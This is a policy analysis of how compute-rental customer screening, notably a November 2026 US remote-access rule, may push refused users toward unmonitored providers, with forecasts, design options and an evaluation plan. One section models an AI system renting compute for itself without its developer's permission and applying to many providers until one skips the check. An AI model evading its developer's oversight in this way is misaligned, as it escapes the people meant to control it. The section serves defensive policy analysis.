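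A compute rule will probably refuse mostly harmless companies with the wrong owner or missing documents. The few dangerous customers it refuses have the strongest reason to keep looking for another provider. An average switching rate for all refused customers would therefore be misleading even if measured perfectly, so it is better to forecast each kind of user separately.

#### What makes an unmonitored user worse

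For compute, $r$ has two main parts. Let $p$ be the share of a user's harm that a screened provider's monitoring prevents, and let $s$ be the compute the user gets after moving, as a fraction of what it had. If harm is proportional to compute, then

$$r=\frac{s}{1-p}$$

Suppose a hacking group would do 100 units of damage without monitoring, and monitoring prevents 20 of them. The group does 80 units of damage at a monitored provider and 100 at an unmonitored one with the same compute, so $r$ is 100/80, or 1.25. For $r$ to reach the opioid ratio of 6, monitoring would have to prevent 83 percent of the damage.

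If monitoring prevents no harm and customers gain no compute by moving, $r$ is at most 1, and total harm cannot rise because $b$ and $c$ cannot add up to more than 1. Without a gain in compute, displacement therefore increases harm only if monitoring was already preventing some. Providers have so far had little duty to check their customers, so monitoring may not have prevented much. Refusing customers would mean losing more protection under a scheme with continuous monitoring, like Egan and Heim's.

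### Forecasts for four kinds of user

The table applies the formula to the three types of risky user that customer screening is meant to catch, and to a lawful customer that dislikes being checked. No study has measured any of these values for compute, so they are guesses informed by the evidence on each group. The discussion after the table varies them to find which ones determine the answer. Harm before the rule is set to 1 in each row, so the rows cannot be added together or compared for size.

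| User | Finds another screened provider ($b$) | Goes unmonitored ($c$) | Compute kept ($s$) | Harm monitoring prevented ($p$) | $r$ | Harm after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed developer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Criminal group | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Lawful customer who values privacy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| AI system renting for itself | 0 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.84 |

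#### A state-backed developer

Suppose a laboratory with military ties rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and loses access to them because of the November rule. It is very unlikely to give up. It might use H200s that a Chinese data center has imported legally and promised to screen, or stay below the threshold at a data center that still accepts it. Both options count as screened. More likely, it will turn to smuggled chips, Huawei chips or a shell company that hides its owners. The table is based on the assumption that seven in ten such users do this.

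The most important assumption is how much compute the laboratory can replace. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad, out of a total of 2.8 million. To replace all of it, smuggling and domestic production together would have to grow by about three-quarters. If they replaced half, China's total would fall by 18 percent. The table's value of 0.5 for $s$ reflects this.

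If the laboratory instead recovered all the compute it had lost, harm after the rule would be 0.98, compared with 1 before. Harm would exceed 1 only if the laboratory ended up with slightly more compute than it started with. A patient buyer could achieve this, since owning a smuggled chip for four years costs about 30 percent less per hour than renting one at $2 an hour. Electricity, buildings and staff would probably cancel the saving, but nobody could switch the chip off remotely.

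The result is worse when a laboratory was renting from an American cloud with good monitoring. If that monitoring had prevented half of the harm and the laboratory then replaced all its compute, harm after the rule would be 1.6. There are probably few such laboratories, since Chinese companies seem to have avoided American data centers for fear of surveillance.

There is perhaps a 75 percent chance that the November rule will reduce the harm from this group over its first two years. The main risks to this forecast are that sellers relax once the publicity fades, or that BIS grants licenses to most of the tenants it could refuse. In either case the laboratory would stay where it was, so the rule would have failed without causing displacement.

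The estimate also assumes that harm rises in proportion to compute. If the danger comes from training one model of a certain strength, a laboratory with half the compute might still train that model in twice the time.

#### A criminal group

There is no published evidence on where criminals go when a cloud provider turns them away. The November rule does not screen most criminals, so this forecast is about a broader identity rule like the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

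Ransomware gangs that want one server have many alternatives, so the table assumes that only one in ten gives up. Three in ten use false documents or a stolen account to get into another provider that screens customers, and the other six find a provider that doesn't. They lose no compute, so $s$ is 1.

On these numbers, total harm barely changes. Whether the rule helps or hurts depends on $p$, the share of harm that monitoring had been preventing. If providers had been preventing none, harm would fall to 0.90. If they had been preventing half by closing abusive accounts, harm would rise to 1.50. Harm would stay the same if $p$ were about 14 percent. Large clouds have teams that look for abuse, but a count of closed accounts would not show how much harm they prevent, because a gang whose account is closed can open another the same day.

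Harm also depends on the share of users who give up. If four in ten gave up and two in ten found another screened provider, harm would fall to 0.70. But a gang that earns money from each attack has a strong reason to keep trying.

The best forecast is therefore a small effect in either direction. The case for a rule aimed at this group rests mostly on helping the police identify people after an attack, because the rule will not keep many of them off the internet.

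#### A lawful customer who values privacy

A drug company that guards its research, or a French startup that distrusts American surveillance, may leave a provider before being refused service. Allison and Triolo describe a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American rules threatened privacy and trade secrets. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, judged customer screening incompatible with other regulations, such as privacy rules.

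The switching rate for this group could be very high without making anyone less safe, because these customers do almost no harm. Multiplying that harm by 0.90, or by 5, still gives a tiny amount. But switching does hurt American cloud companies, which lose business, and the customers, who have to move.

Harmless customers who leave could affect safety in one way, by helping unscreened providers stay in business. Suppose a provider abroad needs 500 customers to cover its costs. Ten ransomware gangs cannot support it alone, but they can together with 490 lawful companies that dislike paperwork. The loss of harmless customers to such providers could then raise $c$ for the dangerous ones. A pill mill had a similar mix of patients, some in pain and some selling their pills.

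For this group, the answer therefore depends on where the forecaster assumes the customers will go. If they choose a European provider that runs its own identity checks, they don't help the gangs. Egan and Heim's proposal to agree on common standards with Europe and Japan matters most for this group. Without such an agreement, the forecaster should expect lost sales and little direct harm.

#### An AI system that rents compute for itself

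The only support for this case in the literature on compute screening is Egan and Heim's footnote about a model that copies itself. Everything else here is an assumption, most importantly that the system can make payments and is trying to run without its developer's permission.

An AI system differs from a human customer in how cheaply it can keep applying. Suppose that 5 percent of providers accept customers without a real check and that the system applies to 50 providers chosen at random. The chance that at least one lets it in is

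$$1-0.95^{50}\approx0.92$$

A person might stop after three refusals, but a system can fill in forms in seconds, so the table assumes it keeps applying until a provider accepts it or all 50 have refused.

The table also assumes that a screened provider would have prevented half of the harm by noticing a strange account and shutting it down, so $r$ is 2 and harm after the rule is 1.84. If only 1 percent of providers skipped the check, the chance of getting in would fall to 39 percent and harm to 0.79. The rule breaks even when about 1.4 percent of providers skip the check.

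Changing $p$ also reverses the result. If no provider would have noticed the system, $r$ is 1 and harm falls slightly, to 0.92. Still, the share of providers that check matters more, because rules can change it. A rule that covers 95 percent of providers would hardly slow this user down, but it could remove nearly every option for a state-backed developer that needs thousands of connected chips.

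The forecast for this group is the least certain of the four. It also depends on factors outside the cloud market, such as whether a developer notices that its model is running somewhere else.

### The cost of lost warning

The formula counts only the harm that users do and leaves out the value of knowing about them. A provider that sees a customer's orders double each month can tell the authorities, who can then watch the customer, warn allies or change the export rules. Heim and Egan wanted to collect such signals even from small customers. They suggested that a sudden increase in small Chinese rentals could mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or renting abroad for minor work to free chips at home for training.

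To include this, let $w$ be the value of the warning that authorities lose when one user goes unmonitored, measured in the same units as harm. Total cost now rises if

$$c(r+w)>1-b$$

Losing the warning that monitoring provides has the same effect as a larger $r$. For the state-backed developer, $w$, the value of that warning as a share of the harm the developer does, would have to exceed 0.59 to cancel the benefit of the rule. In the criminal group's case, the rule was already slightly harmful, and any positive $w$ makes it look worse. If $w$ were 0.25, the group's total would rise from 1.05 to 1.20.

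The size of $w$ depends on whether anyone was monitoring the customers. In Malaysia, before November, American authorities saw little of what Chinese tenants did, so they had little warning to lose. The customers with the most to hide had also already chosen places where Washington was unlikely to see them. The customers whose activity would have given the most valuable warnings may therefore have been the first to leave, regardless of the rule.

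Timing reduces the value further. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes twice-yearly reports, and if 90-day training runs start at random times, about half would begin and end between two reports. The authorities would learn of these runs too late to stop them, though the information could still help them judge how far a rival had got.

Continuous monitoring would be much more useful. Egan and Heim proposed warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, early enough for the provider to intervene. If providers adopted these warnings, $w$ and $p$ would both rise, and refusing a suspicious customer would more often be worse than keeping it under observation.

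### How the answer changes with time

The opioid evidence suggests that results from the first years can be misleading. *Opioid Use, Health and Crime* studied Australia after 2001, when a large part of the heroin supply suddenly disappeared. It identified opioid users from drug offenses and followed them for eight years. At first, increases in other drug use and crime, including homicides, offset the gains from fewer overdoses. Most of these harms later faded, but the fall in deaths lasted, saving about one in every 48 people in the sample.

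The shortage is only a loose parallel to monitoring or compute screening, because it removed an illegal drug, while monitoring restricted a legal one. But the shortage shows that users can stop looking for substitutes after a few years. Mulligan's model allows for a similar reversal, because a restriction today means fewer people with a habit later.

Compute screening may go the other way, with the benefits first and the drawbacks later. A laboratory that loses its rented chips this winter can't quickly replace most of them. Heim and Egan warned that a ban on renting would push China to develop its own chips, but factories take years to expand. As they do, $s$ for the state-backed developer would rise from 0.5 toward 1, and harm after the rule would climb from 0.59 back to 0.98. Correct forecasts for 2027 and 2032 could therefore differ, so anyone making a forecast should say which year it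 is for.

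## Design the rule and measure whether users moved

The way a government writes its screening rule partly determines how many refused users end up with an unmonitored provider. US banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and most of the design choices for a compute rule have already come up in that system.

### How high to set the threshold

A high threshold limits the rule to few customers. Egan and Heim expected a threshold at the level of GPT-4 to cover only a handful of models in 2023. The developers of those models could also have afforded the cost of complying, since one estimate put the price of training GPT-4 at $50 million. A low threshold also covers hacking groups, but it brings in thousands of harmless customers.

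The price of an identity check is a weak argument against a low threshold. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that banks spent an average of $15 on due diligence for each new account, with a range of $5 to $44 across banks. Even $44 is less than half a percent of a month's rent for an eight-chip server, though tracing the owners of a foreign company would cost more.

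A low threshold can also produce more reports than anyone reads. Banks and other firms must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. They filed about 167 million of these reports between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Doing so would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent a year.

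A compute threshold also goes out of date. Customers need fewer chips to reach 12,000,000 TPP with each new generation, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover more ordinary customers. Better training methods let customers below the threshold do more. Egan and Heim wanted the government and industry to review it regularly.

#### What people do just below a threshold

People can use a public threshold to avoid a check. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Justice (2018) described structuring as making a series of cash transactions below $10,000 instead of one larger one, and said the government loses valuable information as a result. Some attempts are crude. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a customer cashed two to four checks at once on 31 occasions, each for less than $10,000 but together for more, and the bank filed no reports.

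In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up a customer's transactions over the day. Structuring was also a crime by then. Selya's opinion in *United States v. Aversa* concerns defendants convicted under the 1988 US code, although Egan and Heim date the offense to the PATRIOT Act of 2001.

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide better data because they publish their trades. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommended that exchanges check the identity of anyone trading at least $1,000 or €1,000. In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) analyzed two months of trades on 22 exchanges in mid-2020. Some countries required checks only above the threshold, the United States and Australia required them for every customer, and Turkey had no requirement yet.

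Where the threshold applied, Nershi found between two and eight times as many trades just below it as the surrounding pattern predicted, except in trading between the cryptocurrency Ethereum and the yen. Exchanges that checked everyone or no one showed no such excess. The check was free and customers only had to pass it once, so Nershi concludes that they were avoiding identification itself. Some may only have wanted privacy.

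One remedy Nershi suggests is to check some smaller transactions at random. Suppose a compute provider examines one in ten orders below the threshold, and a laboratory splits a training run into 20 such orders. The chance that the provider examines at least one is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$$

An honest customer who places one order has a 10 percent chance of being examined. The best design probably combines a light identity check for every customer, full due diligence above a threshold, and random examinations below it. Egan and Heim suggested the first two parts as a way to combine their scheme with the identity checks in the 2021 executive order.

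### Large providers only, or all of them

Screening costs small firms more in proportion to their size. In a 2020 study of 11 banks, GAO found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Identity checks and reporting each made up a little over a quarter of the cost.

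A rule that covers only large providers would catch most frontier-scale training but almost no one who wants a single server. A rule aimed at criminals or at AI systems renting for themselves therefore has to cover small providers too. A shared identity-checking service would help these providers, since each wouldn't have to build its own.

### Refuse a flagged customer, or serve and report it

Refusal denies the customer compute now, while serving and reporting keeps it where someone can watch. Which does less harm depends on what the authorities do with the report. Let $e$ be the share of a user's harm that they prevent by acting on it. Harm under reporting is then $1-e$, compared with $b+cr$ under refusal, so reporting is better if

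$$e>1-(b+cr)$$

For a state-backed developer, the forecast harm after refusal was 0.59 times the harm if the provider kept serving it, so reporting would be better only if it prevented more than 41 percent of the harm. For a criminal group the figure was 1.05, so reporting would be slightly better even if nobody read the report. These forecasts rest on guesses, but the difference between the two users is large enough to suggest refusing the developer and reporting the criminal group.

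Reporting only works if the government can process the reports. GAO's 1986 *Bank Secrecy Act* review found that the Internal Revenue Service had built up a major backlog of reports between January 1985 and March 1986. With a similar backlog, a 90-day training run could finish before the government processed the report on it.

A government that wants reports must also protect the providers that file them. Without protection, a provider risks a penalty for serving a dangerous customer but loses only a little revenue by refusing an honest one. Banks have faced the same incentives, and an estimated 80 percent of those near the US border with Mexico ended some customers' accounts over money-laundering concerns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018). Under the November rule, BIS could offer protection by granting licenses on condition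 that the data center reports its Chinese tenants' usage.

### Screen customers or license providers

A government can also decide which companies may sell compute. There are far fewer providers than customers, and a provider can't disappear as easily as a shell company. Opioid policy offers some support for this approach, since pain-clinic laws cut the supply from the most dangerous sellers without a clear rise in heroin deaths.

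Licensing favors companies that already have lawyers, and refusing a license does little to a provider that has all the chips it needs. Licensed providers would still need to check their customers, because they can rent to shell companies too. Licensing matters most for users who need only one careless provider. In the forecast for an AI system renting compute for itself, the rule reduced harm only if fewer than about 1.4 percent of providers skipped the check, and a government is unlikely to get noncompliance that low without knowing who the providers are.

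### Resellers and shared alerts

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the November rule to cover "direct or indirect access", so the license requirement still applies when a Shanghai laboratory uses a Malaysian data center through a reseller. A rule could go further than Egan and Heim's check on subletting by making cloud providers responsible for every check their resellers fail to make.

Banks faced a similar problem with money transmitters, companies that send money for customers whom the bank never meets. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that, of 86 surveyed banks that served money transmitters, 40 closed at least one transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. A common reason was that the transmitter had not provided information the bank needed. If clouds dropped resellers in the same way, honest resellers would lose their supply and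 might buy from clouds that ask for less information. It seems better to make resellers run the same checks as clouds, and to make clouds responsible only for obtaining the records and auditing a sample.

A customer who splits a large job among unconnected providers looks small to each of them unless they share information. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would need to record the same identifier for each customer, such as a tax number or a beneficial owner's passport number.

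US antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing customer lists because providers could also use them to divide up the market or fix prices. Egan and Heim point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have approved of companies sharing information on cyber threats, and they wanted the agencies to publish similar guidance for compute. Congress could also protect such sharing by law. The safest alerts would include only identity and quantity, not prices. Sharing records can also harm people: state programs that exchanged prescription data may have pushed some patients toward heroin, and an error in a shared list could shut an honest customer out of every provider that uses it at once.

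### Customers flagged by mistake

Most flagged customers will be harmless, even if the checks are good. If 10 of 10,000 customers are dangerous, a check that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag about 109 customers, about 100 of them harmless. If those harmless customers can't clear themselves, they have a reason to look for a provider that asks fewer questions, and their business helps keep that provider open.

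A provider should therefore say which document or fact is missing, and a government office should answer appeals by a deadline, perhaps 15 working days. Meanwhile, the customer could keep using a small amount of compute, far below what a large training run needs. However, a precise explanation teaches a dishonest customer what to fix. Providers could explain missing paperwork but withhold intelligence about the customer, which the appeals office would review privately. BIS's case-by-case licensing gives Chinese tenants something like an appeal, but customers whom a cautious chip seller or data center turns away on its own initiative have no equivalent.

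### Acting alone or with other countries

A country that acts alone can start sooner, but users can leave its market. Banking rules spread through FATF, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989. FATF publishes a list of countries with weak controls and tells members to apply extra checks to customers from those countries. Nershi found that most FATF members had implemented the 2019 crypto standard at its minimum level by mid-2020.

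There appears to be no sound study of whether identity checks moved crypto trading to exchanges without them. Nershi's data show that customers made smaller trades, but not whether others left. Company figures don't settle the question because outsiders cannot check them. For example, Binance, one of the largest exchanges, made identity checks mandatory in August 2021. That November, its chief executive said it had lost only 3 percent of its users, according to ForkLog.

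The closest careful study looks at a product ban rather than customer screening. Around the end of March 2025, new European Union rules led exchanges to stop offering their European users USDT, the most widely used stablecoin (a token meant to be worth one dollar). *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026) compares four exchanges that had many European visitors with ten that had more global users. USDT trading fell by about 20 percent on the four relative to the ten. Across all 14, USDT trading rose, and the share of its main authorized rival barely changed, from 17.7 to 18.2 percent.

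The change was not visible in the totals because the four exchanges handled only about 9 percent of the sample's trading. A one-fifth fall there would lower the total by less than 2 percent, during a month when it rose by more than half. The study does not show whether the same traders moved to a global exchange, and it covers only 15 days on either side of the change.

*Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach, The Regulatory Review, 2020) tested whether dozens of government actions in six countries affected trading on 56 exchanges, and almost none had a detectable effect. But some of the estimates were consistent with anything from a complete halt in trading to a doubling, so the study could have missed a large shift.

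People who leave an exchange also tend to choose a similar one. *From CeFi to DeFi* (Ding, Ding and Lin, 2025) reports that after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its rivals' customers moved to other conventional exchanges that were larger or disclosed more, rather than to decentralized ones, which let people trade without a company holding their money. These customers were reacting to a loss of trust, not an identity check, but a refused compute customer is probably also more likely to try another ordinary cloud than a volunteer network.

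Nershi points out that unregulated exchanges struggle to get the bank accounts they need to trade cryptocurrency for dollars on a large scale. This has also kept them small. An unscreened cloud similarly needs Nvidia's chips, so the United States can influence foreign providers even when it acts alone. That influence is weakest over providers that need few new chips, which are also the ones a hacking group could use.

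### Making providers comply

Before the 1985 Bank of Boston penalty, official statistics did not show how widely US banks ignored the reporting law. In 1981 GAO noted that examiners had found violations at fewer than 2 percent of financial institutions, but Treasury and Customs Service studies suggested that a significant number of transactions went unreported. By 1985 the regulators still had no detailed procedures for checking compliance and put their other duties first, according to GAO's *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1985).

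Enforcement then weakened again. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1992) found that referrals and penalties both declined between 1985 and 1991, and that the Treasury let some cases sit until it was too late to bring them. By contrast, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes BIS as now emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder for companies that want to obey.

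BIS could send test customers, some with a hidden Chinese parent company, and count how many providers accept them. Inspecting paperwork instead would repeat the examiners' mistake. Running the test every six months would also show how many careless providers remain, which the forecast for small users depends on.

### Why moved compute is hard to count

Coroners record overdose deaths regardless of where the drug came from, but a model trained on smuggled chips shows no sign of its origin, and any harm it does may come years later. Evaluators of a compute rule will therefore have to track the compute itself, which measures how many users moved but not how much more dangerous they became.

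No good official baseline exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives no estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's range is so wide that even if the rule cut rentals to 40 percent below the central estimate, the total would still fall within the range. Collecting the same few data series in the same way every month would work better, because errors in the level largely cancel in comparisons between months.

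| Indicator to collect before the deadline | What a move to unmonitored channels would do | What else could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price of an H100 at clouds that verify customers and at clouds that don't | Widen the gap, as refused users bid for unscreened chips | Cautious sellers cutting off the supply to unverified clouds |
| AI data center capacity, by country and owner | Raise it in countries with no screening | Growth in demand from other customers |
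| New resellers, from company registers and Chinese tender documents | Increase their number soon after the rule | A general boom in AI services |
| Enforcement cases | Increase them, after a delay | More investigators |
| Chip shipments, including gaps between countries' customs records | Widen the gap between what China and its neighbors record | Errors in customs codes |
| Black-market chip prices in China | Raise them | Seizures that reduce supply |

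Black-market chip prices and the number of smuggled chips are more informative together. If prices rise because refused cloud customers want more chips, the number smuggled should rise too, but if prices rise because customs officers are seizing more, it should fall.

### A study of the November 2026 rule

Comparing Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil with other countries before and after the rule would not measure the effect of the control on remote access, because that control applies to data centers everywhere. The five countries differ only in needing a license for the chips themselves. Suppose Chinese companies cut their rentals by 50 percent in Malaysia and by 40 percent in Japan. A difference-in-differences estimate would show only a fall of 10 percentage points, the effect of the extra chip licensing, and would leave out the 40-point fall common to both countries.

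The comparison is still useful for chip licensing if the countries are chosen carefully. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restored earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so places such as the United Arab Emirates are poor controls. US-headquartered companies offer another comparison because they don't need the extra license in the five countries. An evaluator could compare American-owned and locally owned data centers in Malaysia, but tenants who moved from one to the other would make the effect look about twice as large as it was.

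#### Comparing developers by how much they rented

To measure displacement, an evaluator would do better to follow users. The rule took effect for all Chinese developers at once, as the new OxyContin pill did for every state, so the comparison again has to be by exposure. Here it is between developers that had rented most of their compute abroad and developers that had mainly used chips in China:

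$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta\,(E_i\times \text{Post}_t)+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the smuggled and Chinese-made compute that developer $i$ uses in month $t$, as a percentage of its total compute before the rule. $E_i$ is the share of that total it rented abroad, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after the rule and 0 before. $\alpha_i$ controls for fixed differences between developers, $\delta_t$ controls for changes that affect them all, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term. The coefficient $\beta$ measures displacement.

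Suppose developers that had rented 80 percent of their compute abroad increase their use of unmonitored chips by 20 points, and those that had rented 20 percent increase it by 5. Then

$$\beta=\frac{20-5}{0.8-0.2}=25$$

If the rule ended all foreign renting, about 25 of every 100 rented H100 equivalents would have reappeared in unmonitored channels. This estimate would be too high for the whole market if the heavily exposed developers outbid the others for a fixed supply of smuggled chips, so the evaluator would need to check it against the market total.

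Outsiders would have to estimate $y$ from job advertisements, tender documents and published training details, so the estimate would be rough. There are also few large developers. Borri and Shakhnov had only 14 exchanges, so they reran their comparison for all 1,001 ways of choosing four of them and checked how often an effect as large appeared by chance. The same test would work here.

#### Following the existing tenants

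BIS could follow individual refused customers, which was never possible for opioids. Data centers that apply for a license before the deadline of about February 17, 2027, should have to identify their existing Chinese tenants. BIS could record who these tenants are, how much they rent and from whom, then look for each one again after six and twelve months.

Investigators would lose track of some tenants. Suppose the list has 200 tenants, and a year later investigators find 90 at licensed providers, 30 that have given up and 30 using unmonitored compute, but cannot find the other 50. The share that went unmonitored is then between 15 percent, if none of the missing tenants did, and 40 percent, if all of them did. That range is wide, but it is better evidence than anyone has now. Tenants whose data centers never apply would not be on the list, so BIS should also ask chip sellers to identify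 their customers' tenants.

#### Setting the dates

Using October 2026 as the baseline would probably underestimate the effect. Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had generally anticipated some of the changes, and Nvidia had reportedly begun limiting foreign clouds' Chinese business by early November. Nershi found possible early adjustment in the British Virgin Islands, where Bitcoin trades were already clustering below the threshold before the new checks began on July 10, 2020. That study had only nine days of data from before the checks, too few to establish what normal trading looked like.

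For the November rule, the baseline should be the year ending in April 2026, because BIS warned exporters in May about sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Contracts signed or moved between May and November 18 belong in a separate period. The weeks from then to February 17 form a third period, since tenants can still use their old servers and some chips already in transit had a 30-day exemption. The first months that reflect the full rule will come after the February deadline, and licensing decisions could delay them further.

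### Which results would show displacement

The evaluator should write down in advance which results would count, because nearly any pattern will have someone ready to explain it afterwards.

| Result after February 2027 | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Foreign rentals fall, while smuggled chips increase and black-market prices rise, most of all among developers that had rented abroad | Displacement to unmonitored channels |
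| Foreign rentals fall and the unmonitored channels follow their earlier trend | Most tenants gave up or made do with less |
| Rentals fall at some data centers and rise at licensed ones | Tenants moved to other screened providers |
| Orders cluster just below 12,000,000 TPP | Tenants are avoiding the threshold, and possibly splitting jobs |
| Rentals don't fall anywhere | BIS licensed the tenants or data centers ignored the rule, so there was little refusal to cause displacement |

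Other results would be weaker evidence than they seem. A jump in smuggling cases might only reflect BIS's larger enforcement budget, just as bank reports rose after 1985 because banks had begun to obey the law. A strong new Chinese model in 2027 would not show displacement, since its developer might have trained it before the deadline, on legally imported H200s, or with better methods. Steady worldwide totals would not rule out displacement, since USDT trading fell on four exchanges with no visible change in the total.

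A real shift might be too small to show up in smuggling estimates. If refused tenants added 60,000 H100 equivalents to the estimated 480,000 that smugglers moved into China in 2025, the one-eighth increase would be well within the estimate's uncertainty. Data on individual tenants and on prices are more likely to reveal a shift, but BIS can collect the tenant list only before the tenants leave.
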